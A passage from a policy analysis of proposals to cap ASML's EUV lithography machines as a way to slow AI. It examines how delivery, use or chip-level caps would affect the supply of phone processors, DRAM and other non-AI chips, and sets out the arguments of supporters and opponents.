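# How a Cap on EUV Lithography Would Affect Phones, Memory and Other Non-AI Chips

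## What EUV machines do and what a cap would limit

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the smallest features of a computer chip using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. A handful of chipmakers own them and use them to make the most advanced AI chips. They use the same machines to make the main processors in phones and PCs, and a growing share of DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers.

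Some people who want to slow AI development have proposed a limit on these machines. A limit would affect much more than AI, because the same EUV machine can print AI chips one day and phone chips the next. Its effect on other chips would depend on how much EUV work each kind of chip takes, how many machines there are, and exactly what the rule limits.

### One wafer in the machine

Chipmakers make many chips on a single wafer, a thin disc of silicon. They build the circuits layer by layer, and lithography determines where the lines and holes of each layer go. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares the process to developing a photograph. Light carries a pattern from a mask, a plate that holds one layer of one chip design, to a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where the light hits it.

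Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Lithography machines that project a pattern onto a wafer are called scanners. In the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, they use longer-wavelength light that passes through the mask. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner keeps its light in a vacuum, steers it with mirrors, and uses a mask that reflects the light instead of letting it through.

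EUV light comes from tin. By VerWey's account, lasers destroy 50,000 tin droplets a second inside the machine, each about 30 micrometres across. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview, describes three laser hits per droplet. The first two spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. According to an article in Semiconductor Engineering, a scanner has six mirrors, each of which absorbs roughly 40% of the light that reaches it. At that rate, less than 5% of the light remains after the sixth mirror. A brighter source or a more sensitive photoresist therefore lets the same machine process more wafers per hour, which is one reason the number of machines is only a rough guide to how much they can produce.

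The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages, which move in opposite directions while the light sweeps over a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts and the machine prints the next rectangle, dozens of times, until it has covered the whole wafer. One pass over the whole wafer, for one layer, is an exposure. Exposures measure EUV use better than wafers or chips do, because a wafer that needs twenty exposures takes about four times as much scanner time as one that needs five.

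After an EUV exposure, the wafer leaves the scanner for a long time while other machines develop the photoresist, etch away material, deposit new material and clean the surface. Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says there are dozens of these steps between one EUV layer and the next, and thousands over the whole process. In between, the wafer also goes through DUV scanners, which print the coarser layers. When it returns for its next EUV exposure, the new pattern must align with the old one to within about three nanometres.

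### How many EUV layers a wafer needs

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node. On N3, the 3-nanometre node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, a wafer goes through about 70 layers of lithography, and Patel says that 20 of them use EUV. So even at the leading edge, DUV machines print most of the layers, and EUV machines print the ones that DUV can't print well.

DRAM wafers need far fewer EUV exposures. Patel gives no count per DRAM wafer, but his other figures imply about five. He estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity built with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, which together need about 2 million EUV exposures. At 20 exposures each, the 3 nm wafers account for 1.1 million, leaving 900,000 for the 5 nm and DRAM wafers. The 5 nm wafers would use only 120,000 of those even at 20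 exposures each, which leaves about five for each DRAM wafer. The 2 million is a round number from a conversation, so any count from four to six would be consistent with it.

| Type of wafer | EUV exposures per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm logic, as Chinese factories make it | 0 | DUV only, with repeated patterning |
| 5 nm logic (N5) | 20 or fewer | Assumption: no more than N3 |
| 3 nm logic (N3) | about 20, of about 70 lithography layers | Patel's figure |
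| Recent DRAM, as used with Nvidia's Rubin chips | about 5 | Estimate, derived from Patel's totals |

The DRAM estimate applies only to recent memory bought for AI systems. Older types of DRAM may use less EUV or none. Semiconductor Engineering reports that in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI chip, manufacturers use EUV mainly for the supporting circuits and still print the core memory layers with DUV. But according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, DRAM makers adopted more EUV that year because the cost of each exposure had fallen.

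The zero in the first row of the table also matters, because a chipmaker without EUV can pattern the same layer two or four times with DUV and reach some of the same feature sizes, though this takes extra steps. Chinese firms work this way because the Netherlands does not let them buy EUV machines. A cap on EUV would therefore not limit all chips, or even all AI chips.

### Which products depend on it

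VerWey lists AI chips, smartphones, autonomous driving systems and high-performance computers among the products whose most advanced versions contain EUV-made chips. The first consumer devices with such chips went on sale in 2019. AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models, are now made with 5 nm and 3 nm processes that rely on EUV, as are high-end processors for phones and servers. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was making some of its Panther Lake laptop processors in volume with High NA EUV, the newest version of the technology, whose optics resolve finer detail.

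The main processor of a current high-end phone needs EUV, and its working memory may too, depending on the generation. Its storage is NAND flash, which manufacturers still print with DUV. Losing access to EUV capacity would not stop anyone from making phones, but it would delay the main processor, which does the most to distinguish a new model from an old one.

### How many machines there are

Patel estimates that the world has 250 to 300 EUV machines, not counting deliveries in 2026. Five companies own nearly all of the machines used in volume production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. A sixth company, Rapidus of Japan, has installed a machine and plans to start volume production in 2027.

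The stock of EUV machines has been growing by fewer than 50 a year. The *Financial performance* section of ASML's 2025 annual report records sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were High NA machines, and the other 44 were the standard type, which the industry calls low NA.

That pace is now rising fast. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for low-NA EUV machines at around 65 for the year. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. 凤凰网's *EUV光刻机爆发* (2026), a news item reposted on a Chinese portal, gives a slightly higher figure of 89 machines for 2027 but cites no source, and ASML's own plan is the firmer figure. Patel had expected output to get only a little past 100 a year by the end of the decade, a level ASML may reach by 2028.

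Even so, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported in October that ASML no longer expected its planned output to meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML was studying ways to go beyond the second 30%, and some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Any limit below ASML's plan would therefore remove machines that a chipmaker has a use for.

Building more EUV machines is slow, though apparently not because ASML lacks floor space. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML plans to manage both increases without new cleanrooms. The supply chain is the harder constraint. About 5,000 suppliers contribute parts to an EUV machine, and the specialists who make its mirrors can't train replacements quickly. ASML assembles each machine, which weighs about 180 tonnes, in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships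 it in 40 containers, then reassembles and tests it again at the customer's factory. This process takes many months, so a rule that limits "deliveries" would have to define which point in it counts as delivery.

### What a cap could limit

Three different rules tend to go under the name of a cap, and they would do different things to the supply of ordinary chips.

A delivery cap limits how many new EUV machines ASML may deliver in a given period, such as a year. The Dutch ban on sales to China restricts deliveries by destination but doesn't limit the world total. Machines already in factories would keep running under a cap, so the total number in use would change only gradually. A rough estimate of the pace starts with Patel's 250 to 300 machines, adds the 65 that ASML expected to be able to build in 2026, and compares ASML's plans with two caps that start in January 2027.

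| | Machines at end of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's plans (85, then 110) | 315–365 | 400–450 | 510–560 |
| Cap at the 2025 level (48 a year) | 315–365 | 363–413 | 411–461 |
| No deliveries at all | 315–365 | 315–365 | 315–365 |

*Estimates. They leave out High NA machines delivered after 2025 and any machines that chipmakers retire.*

A cap at the 2025 level would halve deliveries over the two years, but at the end of 2028 the world would have just under a fifth fewer machines than ASML's plans imply. A complete stop would leave it with 35 to 38% fewer. The shortfall in exposures would be somewhat larger in both cases, because new machines are faster than old ones. Neither cap would reduce the number of machines below its level on the day the rule began.

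Buyers of phones and PCs would also notice no effect at first. Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Machines that arrived in December 2026 would still be adding to the chip supply in 2028, regardless of the rule for 2027.

ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster. In 2025 it carried out so many that a substantial part of its EUV revenue shifted from new systems to upgrades. ASML rates its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers per hour and the previous one at 160. If an upgrade gave an older machine that full increase, 100 upgrades would add about as much capacity as 30 new machines. Chipmakers could therefore still add considerable capacity under a cap that covered only new deliveries. Including upgrades would bring the cap closer to a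 freeze on capacity.

A use cap limits how much work the machines do, regardless of who owns them or how many there are. The natural way to write one is as a maximum number of exposures per year. A cap set above current use would restrain only growth, including growth from upgrades. Unlike a delivery cap, a use cap could also be set below current use, which would cut the output of chips that factories are making now.

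Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers per hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 exposures a year. That is enough for 30,000 wafers of N3 logic, or 120,000 wafers of DRAM at five exposures each. Across 250 to 300 machines, a 10% reduction would remove 15 to 18 million exposures a year. If the whole loss fell on N3, it would be about 750,000 to 900,000 wafers. In practice chipmakers would spread the loss over many products, and which products lost out would depend on who can pay.

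These numbers are uncertain. Patel's 75 wafers per hour is less than half of what ASML claims for either of its recent models, probably partly because many installed machines are older and slower. Layers in real production may also need more light, and so more time, than the ratings allow for. If the true average were nearer 150, each machine would yield about twice as many exposures. A cap on the number of machines would therefore leave the number of exposures just as uncertain. A cap on exposures would avoid this problem, but someone would have to count them.

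The third rule, chip-level control, applies to finished AI chips rather than machines. It limits or tracks how many a company makes or sells, who buys them and where they end up. ASML could deliver any number of scanners, and chipmakers could run them around the clock, as long as AI chip output stayed within the limit. The rule wouldn't apply to phone and PC processors, because they aren't AI chips. A machine cap by itself wouldn't exempt them, because it limits only the total amount of EUV work and leaves chipmakers to divide that total among their customers.

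Exemptions could give non-AI chips some protection by leaving named products, factories or machines outside the cap. Exposure accounting could also help by tracing each exposure to the product it was for and counting only the exposures that went into AI chips. It fits a use cap much better than a delivery cap, because ASML delivers a machine years before anyone knows everything it will print.

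## The case for capping the machines

Many supporters of a limit on EUV machines believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international ban on the creation of superintelligent AI. Its web page on enforcing such a ban, *Building the Pause Button*, calls ASML a "fundamental choke point" in the supply of AI chips. Other supporters worry more about who controls AI, or about its carbon emissions. They all make much the same argument about ASML, but they use it to support different rules, and hardly any propose a plain cap on the number of machines.

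### Why they start with ASML

The argument begins with competition between AI labs. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, the policy columnist Yglesias (2022) wrote that a lab that takes burdensome precautions, such as keeping its systems off the internet, falls behind a lab that doesn't. A national law could fix this at home, but companies in a less careful country might then win the race. He wrote that there had seemed to be no way to regulate AI researchers all over the world. Regulating ASML looked like a way to do so, because the labs all need large numbers of GPUs and the factories that make modern chips need ASML's EUV machines.

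PauseAI applies the same reasoning to countries. It doesn't expect any country to pause alone, because that country would fall behind the others. It therefore wants an international agreement that the parties can check. People can copy software almost for free, but chips come from a short chain of specialised companies, each of which governments can pressure.

ASML has no competitor in EUV. It spent $9 billion and 17 years developing the technology, according to a figure Yglesias cites. PauseAI says that probably no company except Zeiss of Germany can make the optics, and that SMEE, the Chinese lithography company, is still at 28 nm with DUV machines. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, chipmakers would probably have no other supplier for years. It is uncertain how many years, because The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* reports faster progress than expected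 on China's own EUV project.

The machines are also easy to count. Only a few hundred exist, and five companies own nearly all of those in volume production. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, write that each one is the size of a bus, costs $250 million and has more than 100,000 parts. A machine travels in 40 containers, and ASML has to reassemble it. AI chips, which a smuggler can put in a suitcase, are much harder to track. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that the chips are easy to carry and that manufacturers produce millions of them a year.

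Governments have some practice with this kind of control. The Netherlands has restricted EUV exports since 2019, and Fedasiuk and Torres write that not one machine has gone to China since. This is good evidence that a government can enforce a rule about deliveries, but weaker evidence that such a rule keeps AI chips scarce, because Fedasiuk and Torres also report that Huawei is about to produce advanced AI chips by the millions without EUV.

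A limit on machines takes effect before any chip exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control of chipmaking equipment as the most upstream point of enforcement and compares it, with reservations, to the limits on enrichment technology that slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If ASML never delivers a machine, regulators don't have to track down the chips it would have made, as they would if a company had already sold a million of them.

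ASML may keep some hold over installed machines too. A LessWrong post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, argues that these machines would keep running for a while after an export halt but need maintenance and parts from ASML, though the writer isn't sure how much. PauseAI reports that the machines have remote kill-switches, mostly in case someone invades Taiwan, so that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". Kill-switches or a refusal of service could cut the amount of EUV work below today's level, which a cap on deliveries can't do. But a kill-switch turns off the whole machine, so using it on every EUV machine would stop production of high-end phone processors and AI accelerators on the same day.

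The single-supplier argument applies to phone and PC processors as well as AI chips. Every leading-edge factory needs ASML's machines, so the company's monopoly gives governments the same power over all of these chips. To limit AI chips in particular, a government needs a further rule.

### What each of them proposes

A uniform cap would limit how many machines ASML could sell, whoever the buyers were. A conditional rule would let ASML sell as many machines as it can build, but only to buyers who accept certain terms. Yglesias presents ASML as a point where regulation could be applied, which is compatible with either approach, while the later proposals are more specific.

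At a protest of around 25 people in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025, PauseAI asked the Dutch government and ASML to limit sales of the machines to customers that accept certain conditions. Customers would have to sign binding agreements to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept verification by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers. If every chipmaker agreed, ASML could still deliver all of the roughly 85 machines it plans for 2027.

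The requirement on business customers matters most, because ASML sells to chipmakers rather than to AI labs. TSMC would have to obtain the commitment from the companies whose chips it makes. A company that designs only phone processors would give up nothing by signing. Google is a harder case, because it develops frontier AI models and designs both AI accelerators and phone processors. If Google refused, it would lose both kinds of chip under a rule that applies to customers rather than products. If TSMC refused, perhaps to keep its AI business, it would get no new machines, and its phone customers would share the shortfall.

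*Building the Pause Button* describes lithography as a place where governments could apply pressure, but it doesn't propose a limit on it. The five things it lists that governments can do all concern AI chips: designing firmware that can enforce a pause, making chip designers use it, licensing the users, finding out where the chips are, and investing in tamper-proof hardware.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom is from PauseAI, propose a quota on high-performance AI chips, which the main chip-producing countries would agree on and then divide among their manufacturers. Chips would count toward the quota if they passed a threshold based on measures such as computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark scores. The proposal is modeled partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled substances, which are based on projected legitimate use. An international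 register would track EUV machines, EUV masks and the equipment for making high-bandwidth memory, to prevent anyone from building a secret AI chip factory.

This is chip-level control, and a well-chosen threshold would exclude phone processors. But a chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography machines as a penalty, which would hurt its phone customers over a violation involving AI chips. That threat would be a strong deterrent, since few chipmakers would risk their whole leading-edge business to make some extra accelerators.

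In 2026, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed another conditional rule in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that they would let ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI work is peaceful, safe, sustainable and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven shares their concerns but thinks only international agreements can address them.

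Terafab is an awkward target for a rule about AI, because it isn't only an AI data-centre project. Zafar (2026), in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, reports that Musk wants it partly for Tesla's edge computing, which runs inside the product rather than in a data centre. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects Terafab's demand to resemble that of factories making millions of wafers a month. If those were 3 nm logic wafers, making one million a month would take about 400 EUV machines, based on the 30,000 wafers per machine per year worked out earlier. That is more machines than the world has.

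Refusing to supply Terafab might therefore help phone makers. ASML doesn't expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, so other chipmakers would probably buy the machines Terafab couldn't. Total EUV capacity would stay about the same, and AI chip production might too. To slow AI as a whole, the condition would have to exclude some existing chipmakers, and those companies make phone and PC chips on the same machines.

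The strictest proposal is an EU export ban on ASML's machines. An opinion article summarised in AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders* argues that such a ban could force a pause in AI development. Most factories that use EUV are outside the EU, so the effect would be close to that of the complete stop in deliveries estimated earlier. That stop would leave over a third fewer EUV machines at the end of 2028 than ASML's plans imply. A ban on all of ASML's machines would also cover its DUV scanners, so it would affect far more products than an EUV cap.

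| Proposal | Type of rule | What it says about non-AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, Amsterdam protest | Conditional sale of machines | Nothing about phones or memory; it says that beneficial AI, such as medical research, would continue |
| PauseAI, *Building the Pause Button* | Controls on AI chips | Nothing about phones or ordinary memory; it notes that makers of high-bandwidth memory use EUV |
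| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Quota on AI chips, register of machines | The quota covers only high-performance AI chips; its description doesn't discuss phones or ordinary memory |
| Maheshwari and Barten, as van Gerven reports them | Conditional sale of machines | No exemption reported |
| Export-ban article, as AInauten summarises it | Uniform ban on exports | No exemption in the summary |

Some people would withhold the machines for reasons other than limiting AI. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, Boekestijn (2026) proposes stopping deliveries to the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American AI models. If the threat worked, deliveries would continue and more people would use the models.

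### When the cost would be worth paying

PauseAI understandably says little about phones. It believes that superintelligent AI puts every life on earth at risk, and a delayed phone hardly matters by comparison. This reasoning is strong even for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. The world has about 8 billion people, so if a cap reduced the chance that AI kills all of them by one in 100,000, it would save roughly 80,000 lives in expectation. Many people would accept slower phones and more expensive memory for that, though chip shortages also affect things that matter more than phones.

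The calculation works only if the cap reduces the risk, and to do that it has to reduce the supply of AI chips. If AI companies outbid phone makers for the remaining EUV capacity, phone buyers would pay for the cap and the risk would stay about the same. The calculation also fails if Chinese factories can make up the difference with DUV.

The cap would also have to work in time. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that AI labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. A delivery cap from January 2027 would come too late for that, because a machine's first chips appear more than a year after it arrives. People who expect danger that soon should want a use cap set below today's level. If the danger is further off, a delivery cap has more time to work, and phone makers have more time to adapt. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing a given AI capability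 needs, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, so a fixed limit on hardware would cause less delay each year.

Someone would also have to use the delay. Al Ramiah and colleagues want limits on chip production partly to give regulators time to introduce safety evaluations and further controls. If nobody did that work, a cap might only postpone the same danger, while phone buyers paid for the delay.

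For a uniform cap, the hardest condition to meet is that no narrower rule could do the job. The quota that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose is narrower, and it doesn't depend on new hardware. It does require several chip-producing countries to agree, and inspectors to check factory records against actual output. The controls they would build into the chips have other weaknesses:

- Tamper-proof modules that monitor each chip need several years of research.
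- Licences enforced by a chip's firmware could be ready within a year, but would offer little resistance to tampering.
- Limits on connecting chips into large clusters could also be ready within a year, but DeepMind researchers have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

The Dutch government already licenses EUV exports and could refuse more of them without waiting for a treaty, though Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* stresses how much of the decision lies with Washington. A uniform cap is therefore easiest to defend as a stopgap. It would hurt phone and memory production in a way that a good chip quota would not, but governments could impose it sooner and lift it once a quota was working.

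## The case against capping the machines

Some opponents of a machine cap worry about AI as much as the cap's supporters do, but they would control AI chips instead and leave chipmakers free to expand production for phones and PCs. Others think restricting the machines is the wrong way to deal with AI. They can cite years of warnings from ASML that broad restrictions would harm ordinary products, though those warnings were about exports to China.

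### Controlling the chips instead

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty based on controlling chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears human extinction from AI as much as PauseAI does. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban large AI training runs, possibly for decades. AI chips would stay legal so that people could keep using existing AI models, but inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are used for.

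Article VI of the draft deals with chip production. Its main rules are:

- Inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication until its owner installs it in a declared data centre. Tracking covers the logic chip, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
- An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses.
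- Members of the agreement can trade AI chips with each other. The treaty's technical body tracks each sale and normally approves it.
- Members can trade other advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, without restriction. "Advanced" means 28 nm or finer, which includes many chips that need no EUV.
- Any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs the consensus of the Executive Council, even between members.
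- Countries outside the agreement normally get neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them, and they need authorisation to buy other advanced chips.

The rules are stricter for equipment than for chips because equipment lasts longer. An AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then leave.

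A machine cap would tend to make phones and memory scarcer, whereas a yearly limit on AI chips could make them cheaper. By Patel's figures, each gigawatt of Nvidia Rubin systems left unbuilt would free capacity for 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. If each logic wafer yielded 500 phone processors, the logic wafers would supply more than 27 million phones. The gain might shrink over time, because chipmakers with less AI revenue would probably order fewer scanners.

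Article VI would also cover AI chips made without EUV, such as Huawei's, which an EUV cap would miss. The rest of the agreement deals with chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues argue that controlling new chips isn't enough, because the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips. A machine cap would leave every existing AI chip running unmonitored.

They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for the loss of a fifth of the world's AI computing in two to three months, and for a loss of 35 to 38% in about five months. Those percentages are roughly the shortfalls in EUV machines estimated earlier for the end of 2028, the first under a cap at the 2025 level and the second under a complete stop. The shortfall would keep growing after 2028, so a lasting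 cap would gain more time. Still, a cap would work much better alongside limits on research into algorithms, which Scher and colleagues also propose.

The weakness of their plan is political. They acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to agree to it, and suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures. Someone could accept everything they say about chip-level control and still want a machine cap as a stopgap.

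### Telling chips apart, and telling machines apart

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring of AI chip production to have "relatively small spillover effects". They recognise that some of the same processes also make smartphone chips, but write that the two kinds of chip are "easily differentiated". Current AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in modern AI.

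The most important AI chips today are easy to identify. Any competent inspector could tell an Nvidia accelerator, surrounded by stacks of HBM, from a phone processor. But Scher and colleagues describe these features as a snapshot, and chip designers would have a strong reason to change them if a quota depended on them. Scher and colleagues also concede in their notes on definitions that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips. Their list of AI chips includes NPUs, the neural processing units that phone makers build into their main processors. A phone processor would probably still fall outside the definition, which covers chips designed primarily for AI.

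For data centres, the draft avoids the problem by counting the total computing power of a group of chips and requiring monitoring above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. That test doesn't work in a chip factory, because the chips there aren't connected to anything yet.

Chipmaking machines are harder to sort into AI and non-AI than chips are. The draft has one set of rules for AI chip equipment and another for equipment that makes other advanced chips. It defines the first kind as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, such as lithography equipment. An EUV scanner at TSMC fits that definition, but it also makes phone processors, and members are supposed to trade the equipment for those freely. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definitions to an annex that they haven't written.

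That annex would determine whether the agreement contains a machine cap. If it classified every EUV scanner as AI chip equipment, each of the roughly 85 machines that ASML plans for 2027 would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, including any that Intel wanted for laptop processors. If either government refused them all, phone and PC makers would face the same complete stop in deliveries as under an export ban. If the annex covered only scanners bought for AI chips, a chipmaker could order scanners for phone processors and later use them for AI accelerators, unless inspectors kept monitoring what each machine printed.

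Taiwan is a further difficulty because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there, and the draft normally denies AI chip equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections and consider itself bound without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many phone companies depend on TSMC, so they would need this arrangement to work.

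*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same two classes of equipment and is missing the same annex. It sets no yearly limit on AI chips and doesn't require consensus for equipment sales. Its 15-member council would make most decisions by majority, so no single government could block new phone chip capacity. But the draft would also restrict research on making "AI-relevant chips" more advanced. Accelerators and phone processors usually use the same generation of manufacturing process, so this restriction could slow progress in phones even if factories could buy all the scanners they wanted.

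If inspectors can't track production or prevent smuggling, Scher and colleagues' fallback is to ban all new AI chips. This would free even more capacity for other products. Inspectors would still have to tell AI chips from other chips to check that factories made only non-AI ones.

For phone and memory makers, the safest version of Article VI would monitor EUV machines without requiring approval for each sale. Inspectors could use the machines' locations to look for secret AI chip production, while the limits would apply only to finished AI chips. However, a country could build up a large stock of machines and switch them to AI chips after leaving the agreement, which the consensus rule is meant to prevent.

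### Leaving the machines alone

Van Gerven replied to Maheshwari and Barten in a July 2026 editorial in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips. Van Gerven agrees with them that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight, if they are even willing to try, and adds that society isn't preparing adequately for AI's risks or its enormous potential. But van Gerven rejects export bans and would rely on international agreements instead.

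Scher and colleagues also want an international agreement, and theirs includes rules for equipment. Van Gerven's argument counts most clearly against a restriction that the Netherlands or Europe imposes alone, because other governments could still develop AI with the chips they have.

The other argument against capping the machines is that a cap would harm ordinary products. ASML has warned about this repeatedly, but its best-known warnings are several years old and concern DUV machines for China. In July 2022, during a global chip shortage, the United States was considering wider limits on sales to China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, urged caution because China was an important supplier of mainstream chips, according to Electronic Design's *ASML Warns Against U.S. Push to Block Equipment Sales to China* (2022).

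Wennink went further at a press conference in January 2023, saying the restrictions could affect chips in everyday products "from cars to washing machines to PCs to smartphones", according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. He also said that excessive export controls could reduce chip supply and would very likely raise costs, according to AJOT, a transport trade publication.

Wennink was worried about a broad ban on DUV machines for China, on top of the existing EUV ban (Meyer, 2023, *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese production*). The Dutch, American and Japanese governments then reached a deal that looked narrower, so it didn't test his prediction.

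An EUV cap would affect fewer products than a ban on all of ASML's exports. Cars and washing machines mostly use chips from older processes, which DUV machines print, so an EUV cap would not affect most of those chips. The most advanced processors for self-driving cars are an exception. PCs and phones would be exposed under either rule, because they need chips from both kinds of machine. Wennink's warning is therefore a stronger argument against a full export ban than against an EUV cap.

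In another respect, a worldwide cap would be worse than the restrictions ASML has warned about, because chipmakers elsewhere couldn't add machines to make up the lost capacity. The Match Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban ASML from shipping DUV machines to Chinese buyers and from servicing the ones they have, according to the South China Morning Post. Responding to the bill, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that the world would still need the capacity, so someone elsewhere would have to build more than planned (Sterling and Vifflin, Reuters, April 2026). ASML (2024) similarly didn't expect earlier American restrictions to change its long-term demand scenarios, because those depend on how many wafers the world needs and not on where chipmakers produce them.

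If one region can't buy machines, chipmakers elsewhere can buy them and make up some of the lost chip production. A worldwide cap would prevent this, and the shortage would last until chipmakers made more chips with their existing machines or the cap ended.

ASML has an interest in selling machines, so its warnings deserve some suspicion. Wennink complained in 2023 that the company had "given up enough" when it lost EUV sales to China. But he also admitted that governments' efforts to build their own chip industries were, on balance, good for ASML, because a less efficient industry needs more machines. His claim that fragmentation raises the cost of chips is more credible because he expected ASML to profit from that fragmentation.

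A cap could also weaken ASML's monopoly, which is what makes a cap possible. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders in April 2026 that late delivery was the biggest threat to the company's position, because customers would look for other suppliers and technologies. He described the start-ups Substrate, xLight and Lace as "ideas, not competition today". A cap would keep customers waiting however fast ASML could build machines, which would give them more reason to fund start-ups like these.

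ASML's Dassen made a related argument in October 2026, saying the Match Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-linked Global Times. That warning concerns DUV and applies less to an EUV cap, because China already has strong reasons to develop its own EUV machines. A cap would create a new incentive to develop alternatives mainly for chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which can now rely on ASML.

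Some security analysts would oppose leaving the machines alone. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that controlling chipmaking machines matters more than controlling any specific chip. But its concern is Chinese military power, and a country can deny machines to China without limiting how many the rest of the world buys.

### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of a cap disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and how much hardship reducing that danger would justify. They also rely on different factual claims, which evidence from the chip industry could support or refute.

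| Claim | Who needs it to be true | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| If a cap cut EUV exposures by 10%, AI chip output would fall by close to 10% | Supporters of a cap | How much EUV capacity AI uses, and which customers lost wafers in recent shortages |
| Chipmakers without EUV couldn't replace most of the AI chips that a cap prevented | Supporters of a cap | The output and performance of AI chips made with DUV alone |
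| Inspectors can tell AI memory from ordinary memory before it leaves the factory | Supporters of chip-level control, or of a cap that exempts ordinary memory | The step at which HBM production starts to differ |
| A chipmaker couldn't move a scanner from phone chips to AI chips without inspectors noticing | Supporters of exemptions, or of separate rules for AI chip equipment | How long a switch takes and what records it leaves |
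| A technical threshold can cover nearly all chips useful for large-scale AI and very few consumer chips | Supporters of chip-level control | How gaming graphics cards and other consumer chips compare with AI accelerators |
| Governments could enforce a machine cap at least a year sooner than a chip quota | People who want a cap as a stopgap | How long licensing, inspections and international agreement take |
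| A cap wouldn't bring a working rival to ASML's EUV machines within five years | Supporters of a long-lasting cap | Progress in China's EUV project, and chipmakers' spending on alternatives |

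## How much EUV capacity goes to AI chips

No chipmaker or government publishes the share of EUV capacity that goes to AI chips. Patel's figures imply that it is roughly a quarter of the world's total in 2026. Published estimates of AI's share of chip production vary from 10% to more than 90%, mostly because they measure different things.

### Wafers and memory in 2025

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025 but over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured by value. By its estimate, they also used over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, the TSMC packaging method that joins a processor to its HBM. Packaging doesn't need EUV, so CoWoS doesn't affect a count of EUV exposures.

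Epoch AI had to infer these shares. It estimated chip sales largely from company accounts, then added chips that companies had made but not yet sold. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, and all of them had already used up wafers. It then converted chips into wafers:

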